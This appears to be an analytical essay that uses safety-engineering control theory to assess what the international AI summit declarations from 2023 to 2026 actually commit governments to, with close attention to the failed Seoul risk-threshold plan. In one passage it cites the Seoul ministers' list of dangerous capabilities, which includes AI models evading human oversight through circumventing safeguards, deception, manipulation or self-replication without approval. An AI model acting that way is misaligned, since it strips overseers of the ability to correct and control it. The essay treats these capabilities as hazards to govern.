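# What International AI Summit Declarations Supply as Control Inputs

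## The four summits and the idea of a control loop

The AI summits are international meetings where governments discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence (AI) with companies and researchers. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva in 2027, according to *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI. At each meeting governments adopted at least one joint text. "Summit declaration" below means any such text, whatever its title. "Summit outcome" also covers everything else a summit produced, such as company pledges, scientific reports and new institutes.

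The summit texts are non-binding instruments, not treaties, so they create political expectations but no legal duties. They could serve as a first layer of rules, get governments to share information they would otherwise keep to themselves, or, more modestly, settle which topics officials take up next and by when. Safety engineering has a vocabulary for distinguishing these functions, because engineers who investigate accidents have to know whether a message was an order, a report or a passing remark.

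### Dates, hosts and signatories

The series began with a fairly narrow subject. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) deals mainly with frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. The governments feared that people would misuse these models or that developers would lose control of them, and they were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, took part, as did the European Union. New Zealand added its name almost a year later.

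At the Seoul summit, governments adopted three texts in two days. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a declaration and an annexed Statement of Intent on the science of AI safety. The British government, which co-chaired the meeting, publishes the two together as *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer statement the next day. All three texts appear in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), on an Australian government site. The ministers' group was nearly the same as the Bletchley group, but it added Mexico and New Zealand and lacked Brazil, Ireland and China, which is also absent from the leaders' texts.

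The number of New Delhi signatories depends on the date of the count. India's IT minister announced 88 (86 countries and two international organisations) as the summit closed, Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported the new total on 24 February. Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 signatories, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. The table uses 91, the latest official figure, which also appears in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a reprint of the Indian government's press text. Counts for Paris are around sixty and differ by a few, also because of late signatures.

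| Date | Host | Text | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024 |
| 21 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom as co-chair | Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU |
| 21 May 2024 | As above | Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science (annex to the declaration) | The same 10 countries and the EU |
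| 22 May 2024 | As above | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India; the United States and the United Kingdom declined |
| 18–19 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency |

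Support for the series has grown, but not steadily. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 26 also endorsed the New Delhi text; Nigeria and Türkiye did not. The United States and China, home to most of the companies that build frontier models, have both endorsed the same text only twice, at Bletchley and in New Delhi. A promise about frontier models affects the companies that build them only if it is made by a government with some power over those companies, so the absence of a country with several frontier developers matters more than seventy signatures from countries with none.

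### How a control loop works

Older safety methods treat an accident as a chain of failures: moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, and the tank bursts. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2011) proposed a different model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). She argued that the chain model leaves out accidents in which every part does what its designers specified. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of the Mars Polar Lander in their handbook. The sensors on its landing legs were known to give a false signal as the legs unfolded, but nobody had written this into the software requirements. The software registered the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no part had broken. STAMP therefore treats safety as a control problem, in which someone has to keep the system within stated limits even as it changes.

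The handbook teaches STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis method built on this model, and explains the basic loop with air traffic. If every airline picked its own routes and times, too many aircraft would try to land at Heathrow at five in the afternoon, so air traffic control directs them. Air traffic control is the *controller*, and the flights are the *controlled process*. An instruction to a crew, such as to hold at a certain altitude, is a *control action*. The readings of position and height that come back are *feedback*. The controller uses this feedback to form a *process model*, its beliefs about where the aircraft are and what they will do next.

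A controller gives instructions based on those beliefs, whether or not they are true. An air traffic controller who thinks a runway is empty will clear an aircraft to land on it. Leveson traces many disasters to this point in the loop. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring because he believed the doors to the car deck were shut.

Engineers call the limits that a controller enforces *safety constraints*. Leveson and Thomas write them by naming a hazard and then inverting it. For example, the hazard that aircraft come closer together than the minimum separation becomes the requirement that they keep the minimum separation. A further constraint can require that, if two aircraft do get too close, someone must detect it and prevent a collision. Leveson and Thomas also warn about the word "unsafe". A rule that an aircraft must never enter an unsafe state is circular,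 because the rule is meant to specify which states are unsafe.

Real systems have many loops, stacked and overlapping, and a diagram of them all is a *control structure*. In the handbook it contains at least five types of element:

- controllers
- control actions
- feedback
- controlled processes
- other inputs to and outputs from components, which are neither control nor feedback

The last entry is probably the important one for summits. In the diagram, commands run down, feedback runs up, and a controller's height shows its authority. Two controllers on the same level, with neither in charge of the other, can still exchange information, which Leveson and Thomas draw as horizontal arrows.

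Influence alone does not place anyone higher in a control structure. A pilot who declares an emergency will get a response from air traffic control but cannot give it orders. Authority does not guarantee compliance either. According to the handbook, a control structure "does not assume obedience". Radios fail, and pilots may disregard an instruction when the safety of the flight requires it. An arrow in the diagram means only that a channel for the instruction exists. Whether a government keeps or ignores a summit promise therefore does not show whether the promise was a command.

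Leveson lists four conditions for a controller. It must have a goal, be able to affect the state of the system, have a model of the system, and be able to observe the system's state. A thermostat meets these conditions with a set temperature, a switch for the heater, a simple rule for how the room warms up, and a thermometer. If any one of these is missing, the thermostat can't control the temperature.

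In a structure with several levels, the conditions depend on two channels between each level and the next. The downward channel, which Leveson calls the reference channel, carries goals, constraints and commands. The upward channel, called the measuring channel, carries feedback on what the lower level is doing. Control on this account requires at least two levels, a point Leveson takes from the systems theorist Peter Checkland, who held that any description of control involves an upper level that imposes constraints on a lower one.

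### Where governments fit

Leveson's control structure for a regulated American industry, such as air transport, puts the legislature at the top. Congress passes laws, agencies turn them into regulations, standards and certificates, company managers turn those into policy, and so on down to the people and machines that do the work. Incident reports, audits, hearings and news of accidents travel back up. One could draw the same structure for frontier AI in any country that has a developer. The diagram stops at the national legislature, and a summit of governments would have to go above it.

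In a first drawing of the control hierarchy, a summit declaration is a set of horizontal arrows between states of equal rank, because no controller sits above them. The governments that write a declaration are also the ones it addresses. At Bletchley, the governments present resolved among themselves to do various things, but they could only encourage companies to act, since the companies were not parties to the text.

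Every treaty is addressed to the governments that wrote it, yet some treaties do control what those governments do. The ministers in Seoul mentioned the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members set up an organisation with its own inspectors and agreed to let them into chemical plants. Those governments built the missing upper level and gave it limited authority over their own conduct. We can therefore ask whether the summits have begun to build a similar body. It would have to meet the four conditions between summits, after the chair has passed to another country.

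A declaration could also act through national governments, each of which already has some authority over the companies in its territory. If a joint text changes the goal that a government pursues in its own regulation, the summit has supplied the set point for a control loop that closes inside that country. Leveson allows for quite loose control of this sort. Citing the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, she notes that a higher level may set objectives and leave the means to the level below, but the objectives must rest on explicit criteria, and the higher level needs feedback on how well the lower one meets them. She points to the losses of two Mars probes and a Milstar satellite, for which the accident reports all listed a poor transition from detailed oversight to looser management among the factors. Vague wording therefore does not rule out a declaration as a source of control, although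 it nearly does when there is no feedback.

Delay is a separate difficulty, because control actions and feedback both take time to arrive, and this limits how quickly a controller can correct a disturbance. Less than seven months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, a little under nine between Seoul and Paris, and about a year between Paris and New Delhi. If the summits are a control loop, these gaps are its sampling intervals. Leveson observes that standards can take years to write and so may lag behind the technology. The common answer is to delegate to lower levels that get information sooner, which for AI would mean national institutes and developers.

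She would not consider such delegation a defect. In her view, safety does not always require government regulation, and it is better for company managers to take responsibility because they directly control design and operation. Governments have to step in when companies cannot or will not do so. She firmly requires only that somebody distribute the responsibilities sensibly. A declaration that left most of the work to developers could therefore be part of a sound structure if it, or something connected with it, made clear who is responsible for what.

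### A test for each reading

An assessment of the declarations is useful only if a declaration could fail it. Each test below covers both the wording and what happened after the summit, because wording alone cannot show an effect, and later events may have had other causes.

A declaration sets a constraint if it states a condition that some system or actor must satisfy, identifies who is responsible, and links the condition to a hazard. The condition must be definite enough for an outsider to tell a breach from compliance. "AI should be safe" is too vague, as is the rule against unsafe aircraft. After the summit, someone with authority over the responsible party must also treat the condition as a requirement, for instance by writing it into law or by reacting when a company breaks it. A constraint can still be real if governments or companies break it, and the response to the breach is then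 important evidence.

A declaration counts as producing shared information only if its text commits governments to pass on something identifiable about the AI systems they oversee, such as test results or incident reports, and the material then reaches a recipient that did not already have it. The material is feedback if the recipient is responsible for the process and can act on what arrives. Otherwise it is other input, which may still be useful for correcting somebody's process model. Leveson and Thomas say that just drawing the diagram can expose flaws such as feedback that goes to parties with no power to act on it.

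The content of a message matters as much as its route. Leveson describes how operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant commanded a valve to move and received a signal that it had moved, when it had not. The wiring detected only that power had been applied to the valve. A government's report that it has adopted an AI strategy is a similar signal. It confirms that someone sent a command, but not that any model is safer as a result.

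STAMP has no separate entry for agenda-setting, which belongs with the other inputs because it changes what controllers pay attention to without giving them an order. To count as agenda-setting, a declaration must name a topic, task or date that a later meeting or institution takes up. It is hard to show that the text caused the follow-up. The end of the Bletchley Declaration mentions another meeting in 2024, which took place, but the text may only record what the hosts had already arranged. Better evidence would be a deadline that governments met or visibly missed, or a new body that cites the declaration as its reason for existing.

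One sentence can bear on several tests at once. In Seoul, the ministers planned to identify risk thresholds, meaning stated levels of capability or risk at which a stated response is due, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. As written, this is an agenda item. The work would have produced a constraint if the governments had adopted the thresholds and made a named party responsible for each response. Much of the disagreement about what the summits achieved is over whether to judge such a sentence as an agenda item or by the constraint it might have led to.

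### The objection that diplomacy is not engineering

A diplomat could fairly object that the control-loop idea misrepresents summits, because states don't respond mechanically to commands. Officials often choose vague words on purpose so that countries with opposed interests can endorse the same text. The gain may be trust or the habit of meeting, which a control-loop diagram doesn't show.

This objection has some merit, but it is weaker against STAMP than against most engineering models. Leveson and Thomas count government regulation, culture, insurance, the courts and even individual self-interest as ways of controlling safety. Leveson applies the model to Ontario's public water supply, where most of the controllers are public bodies and the words "controller" and "feedback" fit without stretching. The federal government has to establish a public health system and see that it works. The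 province sets up regulators, funds them and checks on them. The local utility adds chlorine, measures how much remains in the water, and takes further steps if it finds signs of bacteria.

Scholars of government have reached a similar scheme. *The Government of Risk* (2001), by Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin, analyses risk regulation as a combination of standard-setting, information-gathering and behaviour-modification. These correspond closely to a goal, the ability to observe and the power to act. Students of regulation already use this vocabulary to compare how states deal with hazards, so it is not foreign to politics.

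The analogy fails in one respect, because no one has a designer's control over states. In Ontario, law ranks the levels and assigns their duties. STPA likewise assumes designers with some control over the parts inside the system boundary, and an engineer who finds a missing feedback path can have somebody add it. Analysis can also show that the summit process lacks a path, but adding it would require negotiation, and the party that would have to supply the information may be the one that prefers not to.

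STPA is also a worst-case method by design. Leveson and Thomas tell the analyst to look for ways a control action could lead to a hazard, regardless of how likely they are. Applied to a declaration, the method can show that nothing in the structure would stop a government from abandoning its promise, but it cannot predict whether the government will do so. Many governments keep unenforced promises to protect their reputation, in response to domestic pressure, or because they agree with the aim. A diagram doesn't establish causes either. If a company publishes a safety policy three months after a summit, an arrow from the summit to the policy is a hypothesis that needs evidence from the company's own conduct before and after.

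The model also assesses a text only against the purposes an analyst gives it. Much of the New Delhi text concerns affordable access to AI, skills and energy use. Those passages supply no safety constraints on frontier models, which is not a criticism, since they were written for other purposes. STPA can accommodate such purposes up to a point. It defines a loss as anything stakeholders find unacceptable, so a country that feared exclusion from AI could name exclusion as the loss and draw another control structure to prevent it. The control structure relevant to the Bletchley fears takes catastrophic harm by highly capable models as the loss, and a text can contribute little to preventing that loss while serving another purpose well.

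## Whether the declarations set constraints

### One sentence from Bletchley

The sentence in the summit texts that sounds most like a safety rule is in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, where governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems". One can test whether this is a constraint by trying to fit it into Leveson and Thomas's formula, which combines a system, a condition to enforce and a link to one or more hazards. For example, their minimum-separation rule for aircraft includes the reference number of its hazard, and the hazard includes the numbers of the losses it can lead to. An engineer can therefore trace any rule back to the harm it prevents.

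The Bletchley sentence names a system, frontier AI, which governments had defined a few paragraphs earlier, but it sets no condition for that system to meet. Requiring a frontier model to be safe is circular. The governments were especially concerned with "potentially harmful" models, and that phrase has the same fault, because a developer can't tell whether its model belongs in the group until somebody decides which harms count.

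At Bletchley, governments did add that developers should ensure safety through testing, evaluations and other appropriate measures, but they didn't state the result these methods should achieve. Leveson and Thomas recommend stating the result first. Their rule for aircraft that have come too close leaves open whether to install a collision avoidance system, because choosing a method too early can rule out better ones. Under the Bletchley wording, a company could run one weak evaluation, release the model anyway and claim to have met its responsibility, and no outsider could show that it was wrong.

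The link to a hazard is also missing, although a reader can supply part of it from elsewhere in the declaration, which refers to misuse, loss of control and catastrophic harm. In the handbook's terms, misuse is a cause and catastrophic harm is a loss. A hazard comes between them and is a state of the system that its designers or operators can influence and never want to occur, such as a model running on outside servers where nobody can shut it down.

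The sentence is clearest about who is responsible, which the formula omits. But no government committed to holding the developers to any requirement. In the next sentence, governments only encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities.

A complete version might say that a frontier model must not give terrorists meaningful help in making a biological weapon. If tests show that a model can do so, its developer would have to withhold it until safeguards reduce the help below a stated level. Governments could have put this in a non-binding text, even with the level left blank. One of the handbook's examples requires an aircraft to decelerate within "TBD" seconds of landing, and the placeholder at least shows which number is missing.

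### Obligation, precision and delegation

Whether a rule has all the parts of a constraint is separate from whether it binds anyone, and even a binding treaty can have almost no content. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) rates agreements on three dimensions. *Obligation* is how far a rule legally binds the parties. *Precision* is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. *Delegation* is the authority the parties give a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

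How binding an agreement or law is, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives to others vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone else. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act on security and cooperation in Europe was explicitly non-binding but moderately precise. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, is vague about what restrains trade, but courts have the power to decide, and their precedents have made it more exact.

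States are rarely subject to such a court. Abbott and colleagues observe that the actors a vague international norm is supposed to govern usually interpret it themselves. Vague wording therefore weakens a summit declaration more than it weakens a statute.

The table below rates the clause from each summit that comes closest to committing governments to act on the risks of advanced AI. The Seoul clause is from the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The Paris wording follows the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the version that went to EU governments three days before the summit.

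| Summit | Clause, in short | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Resolve to intensify cooperation to identify, understand and, as appropriate, act on frontier risks | Low | Low | Low |
| Seoul | Plan to identify thresholds of severe risk, with proposals before the next summit | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Paris | Will keep addressing risks to information integrity and continue work on transparency | Low | Low | Low |
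| New Delhi | Recognise the development of the voluntary and non-binding Trusted AI Commons | Lowest | Low | Low |

"Resolve" is a fairly strong verb, but the Bletchley governments weakened it by adding "as appropriate", which lets each decide whether to act. Abbott and colleagues find similar softening in binding treaties such as the UN climate convention, which requires action only in light of each country's own priorities and circumstances. The Bletchley clause also gives existing forums no new powers.

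The Seoul clause rates higher on precision because it specifies a subject, a product and a date, but it still sets out only a plan and an "ambition". Ministers said they would work with companies, civil society and academia but did not authorise any of these groups to set the thresholds.

The Paris clause uses the firm word "will", but only to commit governments to continue "addressing" risks, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove that a government had stopped. In New Delhi, governments recognised a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that countries may choose to use. The New Delhi clause gets the lowest rating for obligation because Abbott and colleagues put an explicit denial of intent to be bound at the bottom of their list of indicators.

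When they mark each dimension simply as high or low, they get eight types of agreement. The Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi clauses belong to the last type, which is low on every dimension and is where they also place the Group of 7. The Seoul clause leans towards the type above it, which includes the Helsinki Final Act.

The declarations' non-binding form doesn't explain why their clauses are so vague. Agenda 21, the action plan from the 1992 Rio conference, is also non-binding, yet it sets out elaborate norms on numerous issues. The summit governments could have been equally exact without legal risk. Abbott and colleagues think that imprecision in international agreements is usually deliberate rather than a drafting failure. The vagueness seems likely to be deliberate here too, given how many governments had to accept each text.

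A clause with a low rating may still have an effect, because the scale measures only the form of a rule, not compliance with it. Abbott and colleagues give the example of a sign telling motorists to drive slowly, which may slow them more than a limit of 55 miles per hour if they normally drive at 50 and take "slowly" to mean 40. A vague duty on AI developers could work the same way if developers already agreed on what careful conduct is. Such agreement was doubtful in 2023, when the Bletchley governments wrote that nobody fully understood the capabilities in question.

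### What the verbs commit governments to

The verbs in a declaration show what governments were prepared to promise, and on whose behalf. The next table gives counts for the main verbs that have the governments as their subject, and for every use of "voluntary" and "non-binding". It excludes the verb "reaffirm" and participles such as "recognising". The ministers' statement is the longest of the five texts, so its counts tend to be higher.

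| Word | Bletchley | Seoul, leaders | Seoul, ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise | 2 | 3 | 13 | 2 | 6 |
| Affirm | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Resolve | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Note or take note | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| "Voluntary" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| "Non-binding" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A government that "affirms" or "recognises" something states a belief, which it may find awkward to deny later, but promises nothing. "Encourage" refers to what other people do. Only "resolve" and "plan" refer to the governments' own future conduct, and those verbs are rare in the declarations after Bletchley.

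Governments used "resolve", their strongest verb, only for cooperation and research, and never for a property that a model must have. The four resolutions at Bletchley were to work together, to intensify cooperation, to support a research network, and to sustain a dialogue and continue research. In Seoul, ministers resolved to advance future reports on AI risk. They also wrote four times that they were "committed" to something, but only in the parts on innovation and inclusivity, not in the part on safety.

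*Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* recognises the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI. This repeats the idea in the Bletchley Declaration and adds deployers, but drops the reference to testing and evaluations. The Seoul declaration also notes companies' separate pledges, but does not commit the leaders to enforcing them.

Much of the Council of the EU version of the Paris text is in the past tense. It reports that governments have launched a platform for AI in the public interest, discussed energy, and worked towards a map of existing AI governance. These statements can be false, but because they describe past actions, they set no requirement that a government could break.

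The usual verb in the New Delhi declaration is "take note", which in diplomatic usage implies neither approval nor disapproval. In the copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, governments take note of a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses, a network of scientific institutions and several other products of the summit. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, nine of them describing such products. In the other instance, governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" for the security of AI systems.

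The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, already contains all ten uses of "voluntary" and all three of "non-binding", so these words were not a last-minute concession. It is less clear who asked for them and at what stage.

### What non-binding means in law

Neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul declaration is labelled non-binding, but a text can be non-binding without that label. According to Abbott and colleagues, this depends on what the parties intended. Where the parties haven't stated their intention, lawyers infer it from the negotiations, the form of the text and the nature of its promises. However, lawyers presume that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise.

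Many features of the five summit texts indicate that they are not meant to be legally binding. Binding treaties, such as the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, use the language of obligation, provide for ratification and entry into force, and require registration with the UN. None of the summit texts has such provisions or uses the word "shall". According to the US State Department's manual, which Abbott and colleagues cite, vague undertakings with no criteria for performance often reflect an intention not to be bound.

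For the Paris summit, there is also direct evidence of what one party intended. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that in November 2024 the European Commission told the Council, where the member governments meet, that it wanted to endorse the summit's statements and that they would be non-binding instruments. The document also refers to arrangements for such instruments that the top officials of the Commission, the Council and the EU's diplomatic service made in 2017. The Commission's view does not show what China or India intended, but nothing suggests that they saw the text differently.

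In practice, a non-binding declaration differs from a treaty in what happens after a breach. A state must perform a treaty in good faith, even if the treaty conflicts with its domestic law. If it fails, an injured state can make a legal claim, use any dispute procedure both have accepted, and seek reparation or take proportionate countermeasures. A government that abandons a non-binding promise faces none of these legal consequences, though others may still accuse it of breaking its word and retaliate politically. New Delhi's repeated disclaimers therefore change little legally, because the text would not have been binding without them. They may matter later, because lawyers sometimes argue that a non-binding declaration reflects a custom that has become law, and that is harder to argue about a charter that governments labelled voluntary from the start.

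### The risk thresholds planned in Seoul

The ministers in Seoul came closer to setting a constraint than anyone else at the summits. In paragraph 1.2 of their statement, they recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models that are commercially or publicly available in their jurisdictions. This identifies controllers with authority over developers. The ministers also acknowledged a role in identifying the thresholds at which risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations. Assessors might consider a model's capabilities and propensities, its safeguards, its likely uses and misuses, and its deployment setting. Models that a company uses only internally seem to fall outside the sentence on frameworks, though not outside those on thresholds.

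The next two paragraphs name the dangerous capabilities. Paragraph 1.3 covers meaningfully helping non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 1.4 covers evading human oversight, whether by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating and adapting without explicit human approval. Neither mentions cybersecurity, which had especially worried the governments at Bletchley.

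In paragraph W3, the ministers set out a plan to identify the thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, working with companies, civil society and academia. They aimed to develop proposals for consideration before the Paris summit.

In the handbook's format, this supplies a system and a recognisable link to hazards, but only a placeholder for the condition. Filling in the placeholder would not have been enough, because the ministers planned to find the level at which risk becomes severe, but not to decide what must happen at that level, who must do it, or who judges whether a mitigation is "appropriate". The level is also somewhat circular, since a threshold of severe risk is just the point where risk is severe until someone defines how to measure it.

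Officials soon described the plan in stronger terms than the ministers had used. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release issued the same day, announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds. A British minister then told Parliament that countries had "agreed to set thresholds", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit*. By the summer, the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* said that 27 countries and 16 companies had "committed to setting risk thresholds". This was roughly right for the companies, but the countries had only planned to develop proposals.

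The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, did much of the work that followed, although the ministers' text had not assigned it the task. It ran the consultation jointly with outside groups, asking among other things what requirements should apply to systems that cross a threshold, and received 45 responses. It also surveyed experts. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 people invited responded between mid-September and mid-October 2024, rating their agreement with 98 statements.

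The experts agreed mostly about process. They thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different types of threshold should serve different purposes, such as deciding whether a model needs more scrutiny or whether its developer should pause. They also thought that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that public authorities should be able to enforce them, and that a company should publicly report crossing one. They did not agree on what else the company should do, which the ministers had also left open. They were also divided on how to justify a particular threshold and how much weight to give training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model.

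Some went further and doubted that thresholds were the right tool. No survey question addressed this directly, so the results don't show how common the doubt was, and Schuett and colleagues concede that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The doubt came up again on 14 November 2024, when an OECD expert group discussed the preliminary results. The meeting summary, OECD (2025), reports a comparison with speed limits. A threshold makes sense where risk rises sharply above some value, as it does with the speed of a car, but it may not elsewhere. Some participants also separated two questions that the ministers had treated as one: how large a risk is, which can be a matter for measurement, and how much risk to tolerate, which is a value judgement. For 2025 the group preferred to work on scenarios of future AI capabilities and their effects.

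The closest thing to delivery before the deadline was a two-hour session near Paris on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. The OECD organised it with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests advanced models. The programme, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cites the ambition of the 27 countries and the EU, and lists a first panel titled "Why (or why not) thresholds?"

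*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD's summary of the discussion, explains some of the difficulty of setting thresholds. American aviation regulators accept a chance of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Frontier AI has no comparable record of accidents, and its general-purpose models can cause harm in many unrelated ways. Some participants answered that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Others said it is hard to translate an acceptable level of risk into a capability that someone can test for. The summary ends with open questions, including what to do once a model crosses a threshold.

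By then, only the companies had set thresholds, in the safety frameworks they had begun to publish. None of the OECD products proposes a threshold for governments to adopt.

The Paris text does not mention the plan. Governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits in one sentence and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but they did not mention thresholds or severe risk, report progress or set a new date. France and India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, had both joined the Seoul statement.

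Ministers had no threshold to adopt in Paris because the experts lacked reliable ways to estimate risk, and a number chosen in a hurry might have been worse than none. But the ministers could have extended the deadline without any science, so the broader change of priorities in Paris is a more plausible reason why they dropped the task.

The New Delhi text does not set a threshold either. In August 2025 Schuett and colleagues still considered it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. In Britain, which co-chaired the Seoul summit, a member of parliament asked about thresholds for chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities that would trigger government action. Narayan (2026), a minister at the science and technology department, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that his department does not set thresholds in areas that belong to other departments, and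 named the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence as responsible for defining them. Those departments may have set confidential national thresholds, but the Seoul ministers had shared ones in mind.

EU governments do share a published number. Under the AI Act, models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations face additional requirements. A US executive order, since revoked, used 10<sup>26</sup>. Both thresholds were in place when the OECD opened its consultation in 2024, so neither resulted from the work after Seoul. Compute is easy to check, but Schuett and colleagues found wide agreement that it is too imperfect a proxy to determine on its own whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. A compute threshold identifies models that deserve closer examination, while the Seoul plan concerned what that examination would have to find for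 the risk to count as unacceptable.

### Whether a promise can constrain without law

Many international lawyers would argue that non-binding plans can constrain states, though they would not be surprised that one lapsed. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) defines soft law to include any non-binding promise that creates expectations about future conduct. A state that breaks such a promise may damage its reputation, which makes other states less willing to deal with it. Other states may also retaliate or stop cooperating themselves. Breaking a treaty makes these consequences more severe, but states may still prefer non-binding promises because reputational damage and retaliation harm the violator more than they benefit the other side.

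Guzman and Meyer use SALT II, the second treaty on strategic arms between the United States and the Soviet Union, as an example of restraint without a legal duty. President Carter signed it in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Reagan administration later confirmed that it would not ratify. Both countries still kept to the treaty's limits for several years, each on condition that the other did. Guzman and Meyer admit that one could call this either soft law or mere politics. For whether a declaration sets constraints, the label matters less than the treaty's precision, which meant that each side knew what the other had promised and could respond if it cheated.

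Another of their explanations fits AI rather well. States choose soft law when they are unsure whether a rule will continue to suit them, since it lets them change course more easily. A capability threshold written in 2024 might have been obsolete within a year. Non-binding texts can also lead to binding agreements. Abbott and colleagues trace the binding human rights covenant back to the Universal Declaration of 1948, which was only aspirational. On this view it is too early to dismiss the Seoul plan, because the names it gave to dangerous capabilities could reappear in a later agreement.

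Showing that reputation constrains governments here would require an example of a government that acted against its preferences because of a summit text. It might adopt a threshold at home and cite Seoul as the reason, while similar countries that had stayed out of the statement did nothing. Alternatively, governments might complain when another abandons a promise, and that government might feel obliged to explain itself. Internal papers showing that officials rejected a policy because it would breach a declaration would be stronger evidence. Even if nobody scores such promises systematically, a breach should produce some reaction.

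The handling of the Paris statement is good evidence that governments take care over what they endorse, which they would be unlikely to do if they considered the words worthless. The Council authorised the Commission to negotiate the statement in December 2024, and national officials discussed drafts at three meetings in January. All delegations then approved the result. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) includes a formal statement in which Italy reserved its decision on joining the new public-interest AI platform, citing a lack of detail. Britain refused to sign the declaration. The minister Twycross (2025) later explained in a letter that the government agreed with much of it but had wanted more practical clarity on global governance.

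This care shows that they expect signing to have some downside, but not that a signature changes what they do afterwards. What happened to the thresholds suggests that it often doesn't. Five EU countries had joined the Seoul statement in their own names, and they could have attached a statement about the missing thresholds when they approved the Paris text. Italy, one of the five, was the only member state to attach a statement, and it was about the platform. Some of the five may have brought up the thresholds while the drafts were under discussion, but if so, they did not insist on them.

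Governments have applied this kind of pressure to companies more openly than to each other. In July 2025 a member of the British parliament asked whether the government would discuss Google's compliance with its Seoul pledges. Clark (2025) replied in *Google* that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements. Google's public promise gave the questioner grounds to challenge the company, and the minister accepted that the promise should count. Somebody could ask the same about W3, but it is a weaker basis for a complaint because a government that only planned to develop proposals can say that it took part in the discussions.

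Soft law can also work against binding rules. Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, argue that the two are often antagonists, although most scholars treat them as alternatives or complements. A company that opposes a statutory risk threshold, for example, can now cite the New Delhi text, in which the United States, China and nearly ninety others recognised the importance of voluntary measures led by industry.

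## How summit outcomes reach the companies that build frontier AI

Developers train, test and release frontier models, so a summit can reduce the risk from those models only if its results change what developers do. Governments have tried to influence developers by testing models themselves and by collecting public pledges from companies. Several have also passed laws that resemble the pledges, although it is harder to tell whether the summits had much influence on those laws.

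### Testing models before release

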